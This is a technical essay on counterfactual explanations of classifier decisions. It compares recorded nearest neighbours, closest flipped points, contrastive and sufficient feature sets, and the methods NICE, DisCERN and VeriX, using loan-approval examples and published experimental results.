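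Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary at the point closest to each of 1,000 images, for two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and strongly curved in a few, many of which were the same from image to image. These boundaries were flatter than earlier theory might suggest. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) showed that boundaries can become exponentially more curved with depth in networks with random weights.

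Fawzi and colleagues took 200 of these shared directions and measured how much of various changes to an image lay within them. For small changes that flip the decision, the share of the length was 0.64 in one network and 0.60 in the other. For random noise it was 0.25, and for the difference between two random images it was only about 0.10. Moving from one image towards another therefore mostly avoids the directions in which these networks are most sensitive. This suggests that a recorded image is a poor guide to the direction of the closest flipped point, although the pairs were random and the figure for nearest opposite-class neighbours could be different.

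Published curvature figures for many networks describe a smooth approximation to the decision boundary. These networks are built from units called ReLUs, which make the score piecewise linear. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that the curvature of such a boundary is either zero or undefined everywhere. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring curvature in networks trained with smooth units. They found both kinds of bending at every boundary point they examined. In ordinarily trained networks, the boundary near an image curved away from it on average. It was flatter where it separated two test images than near a single image.

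Paiton and colleagues also looked for other parts of the decision boundary near 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that flips the decision, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network after changes of a fixed length along some of these directions. Without any change, the network's accuracy was 95.3%.

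| Length of change | 1st direction | 2nd direction | 5th direction | 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 62.9% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A change of 0.25 along the tenth direction flips nearly as many decisions as the same change along the first. A single flat boundary could not produce this result, because a line at right angles to the shortest route would run parallel to the boundary and never meet it. The boundary must bend round, or other parts of it must lie close by. The closest flipped point shows only one of these short routes, so a reader cannot tell that others were almost as short. In the same way, a loan applicant who is given only (1.6, 1.2) cannot tell that savings of 1.7 would also have been enough.

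The training method affects these distances and curvatures much more than the network's architecture does. Adversarial training, which includes images altered to cause errors in the training data, made the boundary flatter and moved it farther away. After a change of 0.5 along the first direction, the adversarially trained network was still 65.4% accurate, while the ordinary one got every image wrong. A flatter boundary changes direction more slowly, so the feature sensitivities at the closest flipped point hold for more of the boundary around it.

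A line from the input can also cross the boundary again beyond the flipped point. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew lines between all pairs of test images that their network correctly classified as ships, and 11% of these lines left the "ship" class and came back. Some lines between images of different classes also crossed the boundary several times. Repeated halving finds one of these crossings, which may not be the first. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lending model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more. An applicant with one year would see a flipped point at two years, but could wait until five and be refused again.

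## Can classifiers that decide on different grounds give the same neighbour?

Classifiers that decide on different grounds can easily give the same neighbour. To find the recorded neighbour, a program sorts the recorded cases by distance from the applicant and picks the first one that the model puts in another class. The program uses only the applicant, the data, the distance measure and the class the model gives to each case, not how the model arrived at those classes. Two models that classify the applicant and the recorded cases alike must therefore have the same recorded neighbour.

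Suppose the lender's files hold only customers A, at (1.1, 2.9), and B, at (3, 1), and the applicant is again at (1, 1). The lender might be using any of these three rules:

| Rule | Approves if | Decision on B | Recorded neighbour | Closest point on the boundary | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | income plus savings is at least 3 | approve | A | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 |
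| Savings rule | savings exceed 2 | refuse | A | (1, 2) | 1.00 |
| Income rule | income exceeds 1.05 | approve | A | (1.05, 1) | 0.05 |

All three rules refuse the applicant and approve A, although the savings rule ignores income and the income rule ignores savings. Comparing the applicant with A again suggests that the refusal was about savings, which is wrong if the lender uses the income rule. Under that rule, the applicant could save for years and still be refused, but would be approved after a pay rise of just over 0.05. Two of the lender's earlier models also return A: the one that weights income three times as heavily as savings, and the nearest-neighbour classifier.

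If the recorded neighbour is the 40th closest case in the files, we learn only that the model refuses the 39 closer cases and approves the 40th. A is the closest case in the lender's files, so we know only that the model approves A, and not whether it approves B.

More data can make the rules return different neighbours. Suppose the lender adds the customer at (1.5, 1) to its files. The income rule approves this customer, who becomes its recorded neighbour at a distance of 0.50. The other two rules refuse this customer and still return A. Adding a customer at (1.6, 1.5) would separate the sum rule from the savings rule. But more data separates the rules only if a recorded case lies where they disagree and is closer to the applicant than A.

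The closest flipped point is different for each of these rules, and it correctly shows which features each one uses near the applicant. But other models can have the same closest flipped point. For example, a rule that approves only people within √0.5 (about 0.71) of (2, 2) shares the sum rule's closest flipped point, (1.5, 1.5). The two rules therefore agree on everyone nearer to the applicant than that point, but the new rule refuses A, B and anyone with an income of 5 and savings of 5.

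Neither kind of example can show how a model computes its decisions. A nearest-neighbour classifier that stores one refusal at (1, 1) and one approval at (2, 2), for instance, has its boundary halfway between them, where income and savings add up to 3. It makes the same decision as the sum rule on every possible applicant, so no example can show whether a model adds income and savings or compares distances to stored cases.

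### When an example narrows down the possible models

The three rules are hand-picked, and a reader may have some idea of what kind of model a lender would use. Günther and colleagues build such background knowledge into their 2025 proof, an earlier version of which has the title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with the set F of all scoring functions that the reader considers possible. They then define two smaller sets:

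- F_predict contains the functions in F that give the applicant the same score as the real model.
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the explanation would also be correct.

An explanation is trivial if the sets F_explain and F_predict are identical, because it rules out nothing. It is informative if F_explain is less complex than F_predict.

They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels, a standard quantity in learning theory called Rademacher complexity. Draw n random inputs x₁, …, xₙ and toss a coin for each to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set that best matches the labels. The complexity is the best match, averaged over many draws:

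Rₙ(F) = average of [ the largest value of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) over all f in F ].

When scores lie between −1 and 1, a single function has a complexity of 0, because it matches random labels no better than chance, and a set of functions that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1.

The formula simplifies when there is one random input and the rules output only +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). The average is 0 if all the rules agree on the input, because they match the coin half the time, and 1 if they disagree, because one of them always matches. R₁ is therefore the probability that the remaining rules disagree about a random applicant. Suppose the reader knows that the lender uses one of the three rules above, and that these disagree on 30% of applicants. R₁ is still 30% after the reader sees A, so A is trivial. Seeing the boundary point (1.05, 1) would leave only the income rule and reduce R₁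 to zero.

Under this definition, any explanation that does not depend on the model is trivial. Günther and colleagues give the example of a provider who invents a plausible explanation without looking at the model. A neighbour chosen by its true label is trivial for the same reason. The customer at (1.5, 1) repaid in full and is the nearest case with a good label whichever rule the lender uses. This customer may be a good argument for approving the applicant, but doesn't help anyone work out which rule the lender used to refuse them.

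All models that classify the training data correctly give the same classes to the recorded cases. A given refused applicant therefore has the same recorded neighbour under each of these models, even when the neighbour is chosen by the model's outputs. A reader who has the training data and knows that the model classifies all of it correctly could find this neighbour from the labels alone. The recorded neighbour can add information to the labels only where the model and the labels disagree.

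A true explanation can also be trivial. If someone asks why the lender refused them and the lender repeats that it refused them, the answer is accurate and depends on the model. Günther and colleagues use this kind of answer to show that an explanation can be faithful without being worth having.

### What one flipped case rules out

Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual strong if it is the closest input that gets a different class, and weak if it gets a different class but may not be the closest. The recorded neighbour is normally weak, and so is any search result that nobody has proved to be the closest.

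Weak counterfactuals are uninformative if the reader's set F contains all differentiable functions with scores between −1 and 1. The proof has three steps:

1. Draw n random inputs and give them random labels. The inputs come from a continuous distribution, so the chance that one of them coincides exactly with the applicant or with A is zero.
2. A differentiable function can pass through any finite number of points. Some function in F therefore fits all n labels and also gives the applicant the right score.
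3. Now require the function to approve A as well. This adds one more point, and another function in F can fit that too.

Both F_predict and F_explain can therefore fit any labels, so seeing A has not reduced the complexity. The same proof works for continuous functions and for decision trees of unlimited depth, which classify by applying a series of threshold tests.

A reader who knows the lender's files learns slightly more from the recorded neighbour than from an arbitrary flipped case, because the model must refuse everyone in the files who is closer than that neighbour. But this only gives the function more points to fit, so the proof still applies. Showing ten neighbours doesn't help. According to Günther and colleagues, a set of individually uninformative explanations is also uninformative.

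The result changes if the reader can exclude the most irregular functions. Suppose F contains only decision trees with at most three levels of questions. Such a tree has at most eight leaves, the end points where it assigns a score. Fitting the applicant uses one leaf, which leaves at most seven for other points. Fitting a flipped case can use another, which leaves at most six. The flipped case is therefore informative, because it rules out some labellings that a tree could otherwise have fitted.

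It is also informative if the reader learns the flipped case's score as well as its class, and no function in F can change its score by more than L per unit of distance. If the flipped case's score is s, every point within |s| / L of it must get the same class as the flipped case.

In the loan example, suppose the lender discloses that the applicant scores −1, that A scores 1, and that the score never changes by more than √2 per unit of distance. The sum rule fits this description if its score is income + savings − 3. Someone with A's savings of 2.9 and the applicant's income of 1 is only 0.1 away from A, so their score is at least 1 − 0.1·√2, or about 0.86, and the model must approve them. So the reader can tell that raising savings alone to 2.9 would have been enough, and can rule out every model that ignores savings.

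The reader still cannot tell whether income matters, because a rule that ignores income can give the applicant and A the same scores as the sum rule does. One such rule has the score (2/1.9)·(savings − 1) − 1, which changes by only about 1.05 per unit of savings. If the lender discloses neither score, the income rule becomes possible again, since its score could be income − 1.05.

Strong counterfactuals are informative even if F contains all differentiable functions, because every input nearer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. Günther and colleagues add that no practical method guarantees a strong counterfactual. This is fair for the usual searches on deep networks, but exact methods exist for linear models and for nearest-neighbour classifiers with straight-line distance.

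### Does a worst case over all functions describe trained models?

Günther and colleagues conclude that current methods for explaining single decisions are unsuitable for auditing and other high-risk uses, unless the developer can assert that the function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. This conclusion assumes that the reader knows almost nothing about the model. The set of all differentiable functions includes one that approves A but refuses everyone very close to A. We have some evidence that trained networks are more regular than that, since Fawzi and colleagues found nearly flat boundaries in most directions around their images.

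The complexity measure is also coarse for such a large set. If the set can fit any labels, no finite list of the model's outputs will reduce the set's complexity. A list of the lender's decisions on 10,000 randomly chosen applicants would therefore count as uninformative, even though anyone could use it to estimate the lender's approval rate to within about one percentage point. "Uninformative" here means only that the outputs seen so far don't restrict how the model could classify other random applicants, though we may still be able to make reasonable guesses about them.

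Calling an explanation "informative" can be just as misleading, because any reduction in complexity is enough to qualify. If a lender can prove only that the score changes by at most 1,000 per unit, then A's score of 1 guarantees the decision only for people within 0.001 of A. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not measure how much information an explanation contains, and that nobody knows how simple a function has to be for its explanations to be useful in practice. They note that image classifiers with low curvature can still be highly accurate, so a limit on curvature leaves a fairly complex set of functions.

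They also answer the objection that an explanation of one decision need not reveal anything about the rest of the model. They reply that practical methods find explanations by testing the model on other inputs, so the model's behaviour on those inputs affects the resulting explanation. This seems right for counterfactuals, because saying that the model would approve A is already a claim about an input other than the applicant.

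The main follow-up comes from largely the same group. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) accept that a bank is unlikely to use a very odd decision function, but argue that an applicant has no way of knowing this. They also plot the boundary of a random forest, a common model that combines many decision trees. In that plot, a person who works more hours than the counterfactual suggests loses the favourable decision again. One plot can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the problem also occurs outside functions invented for a proof.

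In the main example from Günther and colleagues, a bank advises a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account to increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be acceptable and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. Neither assumption follows from the counterfactual. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a region around it in which the model keeps giving the favourable decision. It is also informative if it comes with a region around the applicant in which the model refuses everyone but would approve them after the same changes. A counterfactual with neither kind of region is uninformative.

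They therefore propose that providers publish these regions on an "explanation card". They made one for a decision tree trained on German credit data, where the advice to an applicant was to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger amount would also do, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job might alter the decision.

Cards like this would distinguish the lender's three rules. Under the savings rule, the card would guarantee approval for savings above 2 at any income. Under the income rule, it would guarantee approval for income above 1.05 with any savings. Under the sum rule, it could guarantee approval for income above 1 and savings above 2. All three cards would show A as the example, so only the regions would distinguish the rules, and the lender has to work out those regions from the model itself.

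### Models with similar accuracy can flip very differently

Conversely, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) found in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* that neural networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ in how easily their decisions flip. On MNIST, the networks ResNet50 and ViT differed by 0.01 in accuracy but by 0.65 in the share of decisions that a standard search could flip. Two networks that judge film reviews differed by less than 0.01 in accuracy but by 0.19 in the share of decisions flipped.

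The search changes the representation of an input, not the input itself. Each model consists of a fixed, pretrained network and a new final layer that computes a linear score for each class. The search starts at a test case's representation and picks the class with the second-highest score. It then takes small steps in the direction that raises this class's score, staying within a fixed distance of the start. It stops when the decision changes or after a set number of steps.

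The gap of 0.65 on MNIST is hard to interpret because the search used the same maximum distance for both networks, although their representations differ. Doubling every number in a network's representation and halving the final layer's weights would leave every decision unchanged, but the boundary would be twice as far away, so the search would reach it less often. Part of the gap could therefore come from a difference in scale between the two representations.

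The comparison is much fairer when only the final layer changes, because the representations are then identical. Gemou and colleagues retrained this layer several times from different random starting weights and kept everything else the same. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest values across these runs for some of their models.

| Data | Network left unchanged | Difference in accuracy | Difference in flip rate |
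|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ViT | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ResNet50 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Chest X-rays | DINOv2 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Film posters with plot summaries | ViT and RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.59 |

Retraining had little effect for ViT on chest X-rays, but for film reviews, new starting weights alone changed the flip rate by a third with almost no change in accuracy. DINOv2's accuracy on the chest X-rays changed too much for its runs to count as equally accurate. Varying a penalty that keeps the final layer's weights small moved the boundary nearer to or farther from the average case while accuracy hardly changed, and the flip rate fell as the boundary moved away.

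These flip rates still depend partly on the search. Because the final layer is linear, the length of each step is proportional to the size of the target class's weights. If two final layers have the same boundary, the search takes longer steps on the one with larger weights and may reach the boundary there before running out of steps. Gemou and colleagues found that allowing more steps barely changed the ranking of the models, which suggests that running out of steps is not the main cause of the differences. Changing the step size or the maximum distance affected the ranking more. In one example, the standard search failed to turn an 8 into a 3, but a modified search succeeded on the same image and model.

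If the final layer is linear, calculating the distance to the boundary directly avoids this problem. Gemou and colleagues did this for the boundary with the second-highest class, and the distance predicted flips much better than accuracy did. Their predictions improved further when they added the distance to the 20th closest recorded example of that class. Recorded examples therefore contain some information about how easily a decision flips, although the standard search never uses them. All of these flips occur in the representation, and there may be no real image or review that produces the same numbers.

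Much of this variation would not change the recorded neighbour. Two models that each classify 98% of the recorded cases correctly can disagree on at most 4% of them. If the distance measure stays the same and those disagreements are not concentrated among the nearest cases, most inputs will have the same recorded neighbour under both models. A lender could replace the final layer of its model, move the boundary considerably, and still show most refused applicants the same customers as before.

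## Which of the differences between the two cases mattered to the decision?

A recorded neighbour usually differs from the case in many features, some of which may not affect the model's decision. A reader therefore cannot tell from the pair alone which differences changed the decision. An opposite-class neighbour that differed in only one or two features would reduce this problem, but such neighbours are rare.

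### How often do neighbours differ in only a few features?

Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a counterfactual "good" if it differs from the case in at most two features. They base this cutoff on experiments in which people found it easier to learn categories from items that differed in a single feature. They imagine an app that predicts whether somebody is over the alcohol limit for driving. The app puts a man who drank six units in one hour on an empty stomach over the limit. A man of the same weight who took an hour and a half over the same drinks is under it, so the extra half hour clearly made the difference. A woman who drank slightly more over three hours, after a full meal, is also under the limit, but she differs from the first man in four ways, and any of them could be responsible.

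Keane and Smyth took 20 datasets popular in research on case-based reasoning, paired every case with every case of another class, and counted the features that differed. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features. In 18 of the 20, at least 88% of the pairs differed in more than four.

These figures make good counterfactuals look scarcer than they are. The count required exact matches, so two incomes a dollar apart counted as different. A case also needs only one good counterfactual, and in the blood alcohol data, the 1.5% of the 19 million pairs that differed in two features would give each case about 60 if they were evenly spread. The share of cases with at least one is more informative. Keane and Smyth measured this share in five datasets, treating values within 1–2% of each other as equal, and found an average of about 11%. The share of cases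 whose nearest opposite-class neighbour is a good counterfactual can't be higher than that, and may be lower, because an opposite-class case with two large differences can be farther away than one with five small ones.

Keane and Smyth (*A Few Good Counterfactuals*, 2021) propose using the few good pairs that exist as templates. For a new case, their method finds the most similar case that belongs to a good pair and identifies the one or two features that differ within that pair. It copies the partner's values for those features into the new case and runs the model on the result. If the class doesn't change, it tries the values from other nearby cases in the partner's class. Copying from the partner alone produced a good counterfactual for just over 40% of cases, and trying the other values raised this to almost 94%. So for most cases, changing one or two features was enough to flip the decision,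 although the data rarely contained an example. This suggests that many of the differences between a case and its nearest recorded neighbour are typically not needed to flip the decision.

### Copying the neighbour's values until the class flips

NICE, a method that Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, developed for tables of data, removes unnecessary differences by building up from the original case:

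1. Find the nearest training case that the model puts in the other class and classifies correctly.
2. List the features in which the two cases differ.
3. For each listed feature, make a trial copy of the original case with only that value replaced by the neighbour's. Rate the trial copies and keep the best one.
4. If the model puts this copy in the other class, stop. Otherwise, take the feature off the list and repeat step 3, starting from this copy.

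The procedure always finds a counterfactual, because copying every value reproduces the neighbour. It has four versions. One returns the neighbour unedited, and the other three differ in how they rate the trial copies. The sparsity version picks the copy whose score moves furthest towards the other class, and the proximity version picks the one with the largest move per unit of distance. The plausibility version also takes into account how closely the copy resembles the training data, measured with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar inputs and makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones.

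Brughmans and colleagues compared these versions with six other methods on 40 datasets, explaining 200 decisions per dataset for a neural network and for a random forest. The table shows the neural network results. The ranks are averages among the ten methods, and lower is better. The last column shows how often the random forest trained on the same data also assigned the example to the other class.

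| Version of NICE | Rank for few changed features | Rank for short distance | Also valid for the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 5.17 | 5.10 | 94.3% |
| Sparsity | 1.42 | 1.86 | 68.3% |
| Proximity | 1.67 | 1.72 | 68.7% |
| Plausibility | 3.33 | 3.48 | 81.3% |

Brughmans and colleagues count a high value in the last column as an advantage, because advice based on the example would still work if the lender replaced its model. But an example that is valid for both models can't show how they differ. The unedited neighbour was valid for both models 94% of the time, which fits the earlier finding that models with similar outputs share recorded neighbours. Editing produces examples more specific to the model being explained.

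One of their examples again uses the census income data. The model put a 52-year-old saleswoman who worked 60 hours a week and had no capital gains in the lower class. Her neighbour in the higher class was 54, worked 50 hours and had a capital gain of $5,178. The sparsity and proximity versions both changed only the capital gain, so her age and hours did not have to change. The plausibility version used the same model and neighbour but also changed her age, so someone who saw only that version might wrongly conclude that her age had to change.

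### The order of copying

DisCERN, which Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2022) present in *How close is too close?*, finds the nearest opposite-class neighbour and uses a feature attribution method to estimate how much each feature contributed to the original decision. These estimates set the order in which it then copies the neighbour's values into the case until the class flips. The version that worked best uses integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature at evenly spaced points on the line between the neighbour and the case, then multiplies each total by the difference between the two in that feature. This requires a model with gradients, such as a neural network.

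Wijekoon and colleagues compared five ways of ordering the features, including a random order, on five datasets. Ordering by integrated gradients changed the fewest features overall, but by larger amounts. On data about lung cancer risk, it changed about half as many features as the other orderings. The average change per feature was 0.72, against 0.28 to 0.39 for the others, on a scale where switching a category counts as 1. The neighbour was the same each time, so the order alone determined which features appeared in the explanation.

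DisCERN required less total change than NICE on four of the five datasets. Wijekoon and colleagues also report that DisCERN always found a valid counterfactual, whereas NICE found one in only 82–98% of cases. But Brughmans and colleagues report 100% for NICE, which follows from how NICE works. The discrepancy probably comes from how Wijekoon and colleagues ran NICE or counted its successes. They suggest that NICE may return the wrong class when there are more than two classes, but four of their datasets have only two.

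The edited case is usually no longer an instance from the data. Brughmans and colleagues describe it as a hybrid of the case and its neighbour. Each of its values belongs to a real person, but the census data may contain nobody who is 52, works 60 hours and has a capital gain of $5,178. It isn't the closest flipped point either, because both methods only try the neighbour's values. A gain of $4,000 might also have been enough, but neither method would test it.

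Once the class has flipped, neither method checks whether the earlier changes are still needed. Changing all the features a method lists is enough to change the decision, but some of them may be irrelevant.

### A refusal with two separate grounds

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has both a low income (a) and large debts (b), or who has recently missed a payment (c). An applicant meets all three conditions and also rents a home (d), which the lender ignores. The closest approved customer in the lender's files also has large debts but differs on a, c and d.

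| Feature | Applicant | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| a: low income | yes | no |
| b: large debts | yes | yes |
| c: missed payment | yes | no |
| d: rents a home | yes | no |

If a program copies the neighbour's values in the order a, c, d, the decision flips after two changes and the explanation correctly leaves out d, renting. If it starts with d, the explanation includes all three features. Choosing the feature with the largest immediate effect doesn't help, because none of the three changes has any effect by itself. Running the rule on every combination of the three would show that a and c are enough. That takes only seven runs here, but a neighbour with 20 differences would need more than a million.

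Logicians describe such a decision with two kinds of set. A contrastive set is a minimal set of features that can flip the decision if their values change. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines it as the features that are enough to change the prediction if they may take some arbitrary value, so the set contains the features but not their new values. A sufficient set is a minimal set of features whose present values fix the decision, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if every member is needed, even if another set of the same kind has fewer members.

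To be approved, the applicant must have no missed payment and must not have both a low income and large debts. The contrastive sets are therefore {a, c} and {b, c}. The sufficient sets are {c} and {a, b}, because either a missed payment alone or a low income combined with large debts guarantees refusal.

The neighbour differs from the applicant in a, c and d, which is one contrastive set plus an irrelevant feature. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls a set like this, which can flip the decision but may contain more than it needs, a "weak contrastive explanation". The differences of any opposite-class neighbour form such a set, so they always include at least one contrastive set. But the applicant learns nothing about debts from this neighbour. A reader who sees income and payment history change together could also easily think that the refusal needed both, when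 the missed payment alone was enough.

### From contrastive sets to reasons

The two kinds of set determine each other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that each sufficient set is a minimal set that meets every contrastive set, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each of them. The reverse is also true. They derive this from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosis, but the argument is short enough to give here:

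- Suppose a set of features misses some contrastive set entirely. One could then flip the decision by changing that contrastive set while leaving all the features in the first set alone. The first set therefore does not fix the decision.
- Now suppose a set meets every contrastive set but does not fix the decision. Some change to the other features would then flip it. The features that change must include a contrastive set, and the first set has no feature in common with it, which contradicts the assumption.

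In the example, a sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each of {a, c} and {b, c}. The feature c is in both, and a set without c needs both a and b, so the two sufficient sets are {c} and {a, b}.

The same calculation shows what happens when we have only some of the recorded cases. The second column of the next table lists the smallest sets of the applicant's values that no approved customer in the files shares in full. Each set includes at least one difference from every approved customer, so the sets look like reasons for the refusal.

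| How the approved customers differ from the applicant | Apparent reasons for refusal | Apparent reasons that are false |
|---|---|---|
| One customer: a, c, d | {a}, {c}, {d} | {a}, {d} |
| A second customer as well: b, c | {c}, {a, b}, {b, d} | {b, d} |
| A third customer as well: a, c | {c}, {a, b} | none |

With one neighbour, renting and a low income each look like a sufficient reason for refusal. The correct reasons emerge only when the files contain, for each contrastive set, a customer with no irrelevant differences, and Keane and Smyth's counts suggest that real data rarely meets this condition. One neighbour therefore can't generally supply the reasons for a decision, although the complete collection of contrastive sets can.

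Computing the complete collection requires access to the model's internals. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for ensembles of decision trees trained on six datasets.

| Dataset | Contrastive sets per case | Sufficient sets per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 11.9 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| Lending | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 21.1 | 16.4 | 1.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
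| German credit | 66.8 | 59.2 | 16.9 |
| Spambase (junk mail) | 10.6 | 8.1 | 2.9 |

On the German credit data, a decision has nearly 67 contrastive sets on average, each a way to flip it. A neighbour might cover many of these sets, but only by differing in many features, and the reader would then have no way to tell the sets apart.

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that all the contrastive sets are easy to compute for a single decision tree with yes-or-no features. For each endpoint of the tree that gives another decision, one lists the features that stop the case from reaching it, then removes every list that contains a shorter one. The remaining lists are the contrastive sets. No equally fast method exists for listing all the sufficient sets, which can be far more numerous.

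Even an incomplete collection can be useful. If changing one feature alone can flip the decision, every sufficient set must include that feature, since otherwise it could change and flip the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues applied this to a model that distinguishes real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Many of the single pixels that could flip its decision were at the edges of the image, far from the digit. The generator often left a few grey pixels there, and the model had learned to use them. A real digit and a fake one would differ in so many pixels that a reader shown both might never notice the grey ones at the edges.

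The duality holds only when a change to any other class counts. With three or more classes, the sets that lead to one particular class don't have the same relation to the sufficient sets. A neighbour from a class the user asked about therefore gives even less information about why the model made its original decision.

### Finding sufficient sets in a neural network

In a neural network, listing every contrastive set usually takes too much computation, but one can search for a sufficient set directly. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) does this with a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays the same for all inputs in a given range. VeriX goes through the features one at a time and keeps a list of those found to be irrelevant. For each feature, the verifier checks whether the decision could change if this feature and all those on the list each moved by up to a chosen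 amount, ε, while the rest stayed fixed. If the decision can't change, VeriX adds the feature to the list. Otherwise, VeriX adds it to the explanation, and the verifier returns an input that flips the decision.

In its worked example with nine features, VeriX keeps the fourth, fifth and eighth in the explanation. If these three stay fixed, no change of up to ε in the other six can alter the decision. VeriX also produces a counterfactual for each of the three without extra computation. Each counterfactual may change irrelevant features too, so shown alone it has the same weakness as a recorded neighbour.

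The order also matters here. On the lender's rule, with each feature free to switch between yes and no, the order d, a, b, c gives {c}, because renting, income and debts can all change without affecting the decision while the missed payment remains. Starting with c gives {a, b}, because the missed payment can change without affecting the decision while the applicant still has a low income and large debts. Both answers are correct but incomplete. Wu and colleagues order the features by the network's sensitivity to them, which tends to produce small sets but doesn't guarantee the smallest.

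The sets that VeriX finds are also weaker than the sufficient sets defined above, because they hold only for changes up to ε. If ε is so small that no permitted change flips the decision, VeriX marks every feature as irrelevant and returns an empty explanation. For changes up to ε, though, the result is a proof about the network, which a recorded neighbour cannot provide. For a handwritten 2, the set included blank pixels as well as parts of the stroke. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network relies on the blank pixels being empty to rule out a 0 or a 3. Comparing the image with a 7 would be unlikely to reveal this.

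### Which counterfactual answers which question?

A change that flips one decision may not flip others. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish five types of counterfactual by how far each generalises. Their "sufficient" types are sufficient for a different decision, not for the one the model made. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate the types with a classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. The classifier picks the beach on any hot day, the mountains if the day is mild and the friend prefers climbing or the day is freezing and the friend prefers skiing, and the cinema otherwise.

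| Question | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What must every case in this class have? | Global necessary reason | The beach requires a hot day |
| Which of this case's values would change the decision if they changed in any way? | Local necessary reason | A climber goes to the mountains on a mild day, but not at any other temperature |
| Which values always rule out this class? | Global sufficient reason | A mild day always rules out the beach |
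| Which new values would change this decision, even if other features changed too? | Sceptical sufficient reason | A reader goes to the cinema on a freezing day, and a hot day would always change that |
| Which new values would change this decision if everything else stayed the same? | Credulous sufficient reason | For the same reader, liking skiing instead would lead to the mountains |

The last example does not generalise, because a skier goes to the cinema on a mild day. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including every method that looks for the closest counterfactual, give explanations of this credulous type. The differences between a case and its recorded neighbour are also of this type by definition. They correctly answer the last question in the table, but the example does not show that they answer any of the others.

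The credulous type is common partly because it always exists. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return a set of only new values that guarantees a different decision whatever the other features are. Suppose a rule refuses applicants when two yes-or-no features match. Changing either feature alone leads to approval, but changing both leads to refusal, so no set of new values guarantees approval.

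Amgoud and Cooper also criticise explanations that identify which features to change but not which values to give them. Contrastive sets have this problem when features can take more than two values, since only some of the new values may flip the decision. A recorded neighbour at least gives values that flip it. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, instead look for the causes of both outcomes and compare them. For the lender's rule, the explanation could be that the missed payment was enough to refuse the applicant, while the neighbour's higher income and clean payment record were enough for approval.

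### Is one way to change the decision enough?

A refused applicant might not need all this. Amgoud and Cooper cite the psychologist Ruth Byrne, who argues that people affected by a decision often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome. Brughmans and colleagues write that United States credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a low score, and that counterfactuals suit this requirement well. Contrastive sets tended to be smaller than sufficient sets in experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, who think users may therefore prefer contrastive ones.

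This reply is convincing if the applicant only wants to know what to do next and can make the change. Learning that a higher income and a clean payment record would have been enough then gives them a correct and useful answer. But if they can't earn more and could pay off their debts, the useful contrastive set is {b, c}, which the neighbour doesn't show. Several examples that change different features would help this applicant more than one.

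Contesting the decision can require more. Suppose c is something the law forbids lenders to consider, such as the applicant's religion, rather than a missed payment. Changing c alone would not have led to approval, because the applicant also has a low income and large debts. The lender could truthfully say so, and add that the nearest approved customer also has a higher income. But the rule would have refused the applicant because of their religion even if their finances had been perfect. The sufficient set {c} shows this, while the neighbour makes it look as though the refusal also depended on income.

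## Is a more realistic neighbour a more faithful one?

A more realistic example can be a less faithful guide to the model than one that looks like noise. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to change an image of a handwritten 9 until a network classified it as a 7. Wachter and colleagues' search produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. The second method's image looked like something made to fool the network, and the third method, REVISE, produced one that looked much more like a real 7. All three images are valid, and the network gave each a high probability of being a 7.

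REVISE makes its results realistic by using a second network trained to generate images like those in the data. Each result therefore depends on both networks, and a reader can't tell how much each contributed. The recorded neighbour has a simpler version of this problem. It looks realistic because it is a real case, so even a model that assigned classes at random would have recorded neighbours as realistic as an accurate model's. The closest flipped point may look absurd, but it correctly shows the nearest place where the model's decision changes.

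### Patterns that people do not see

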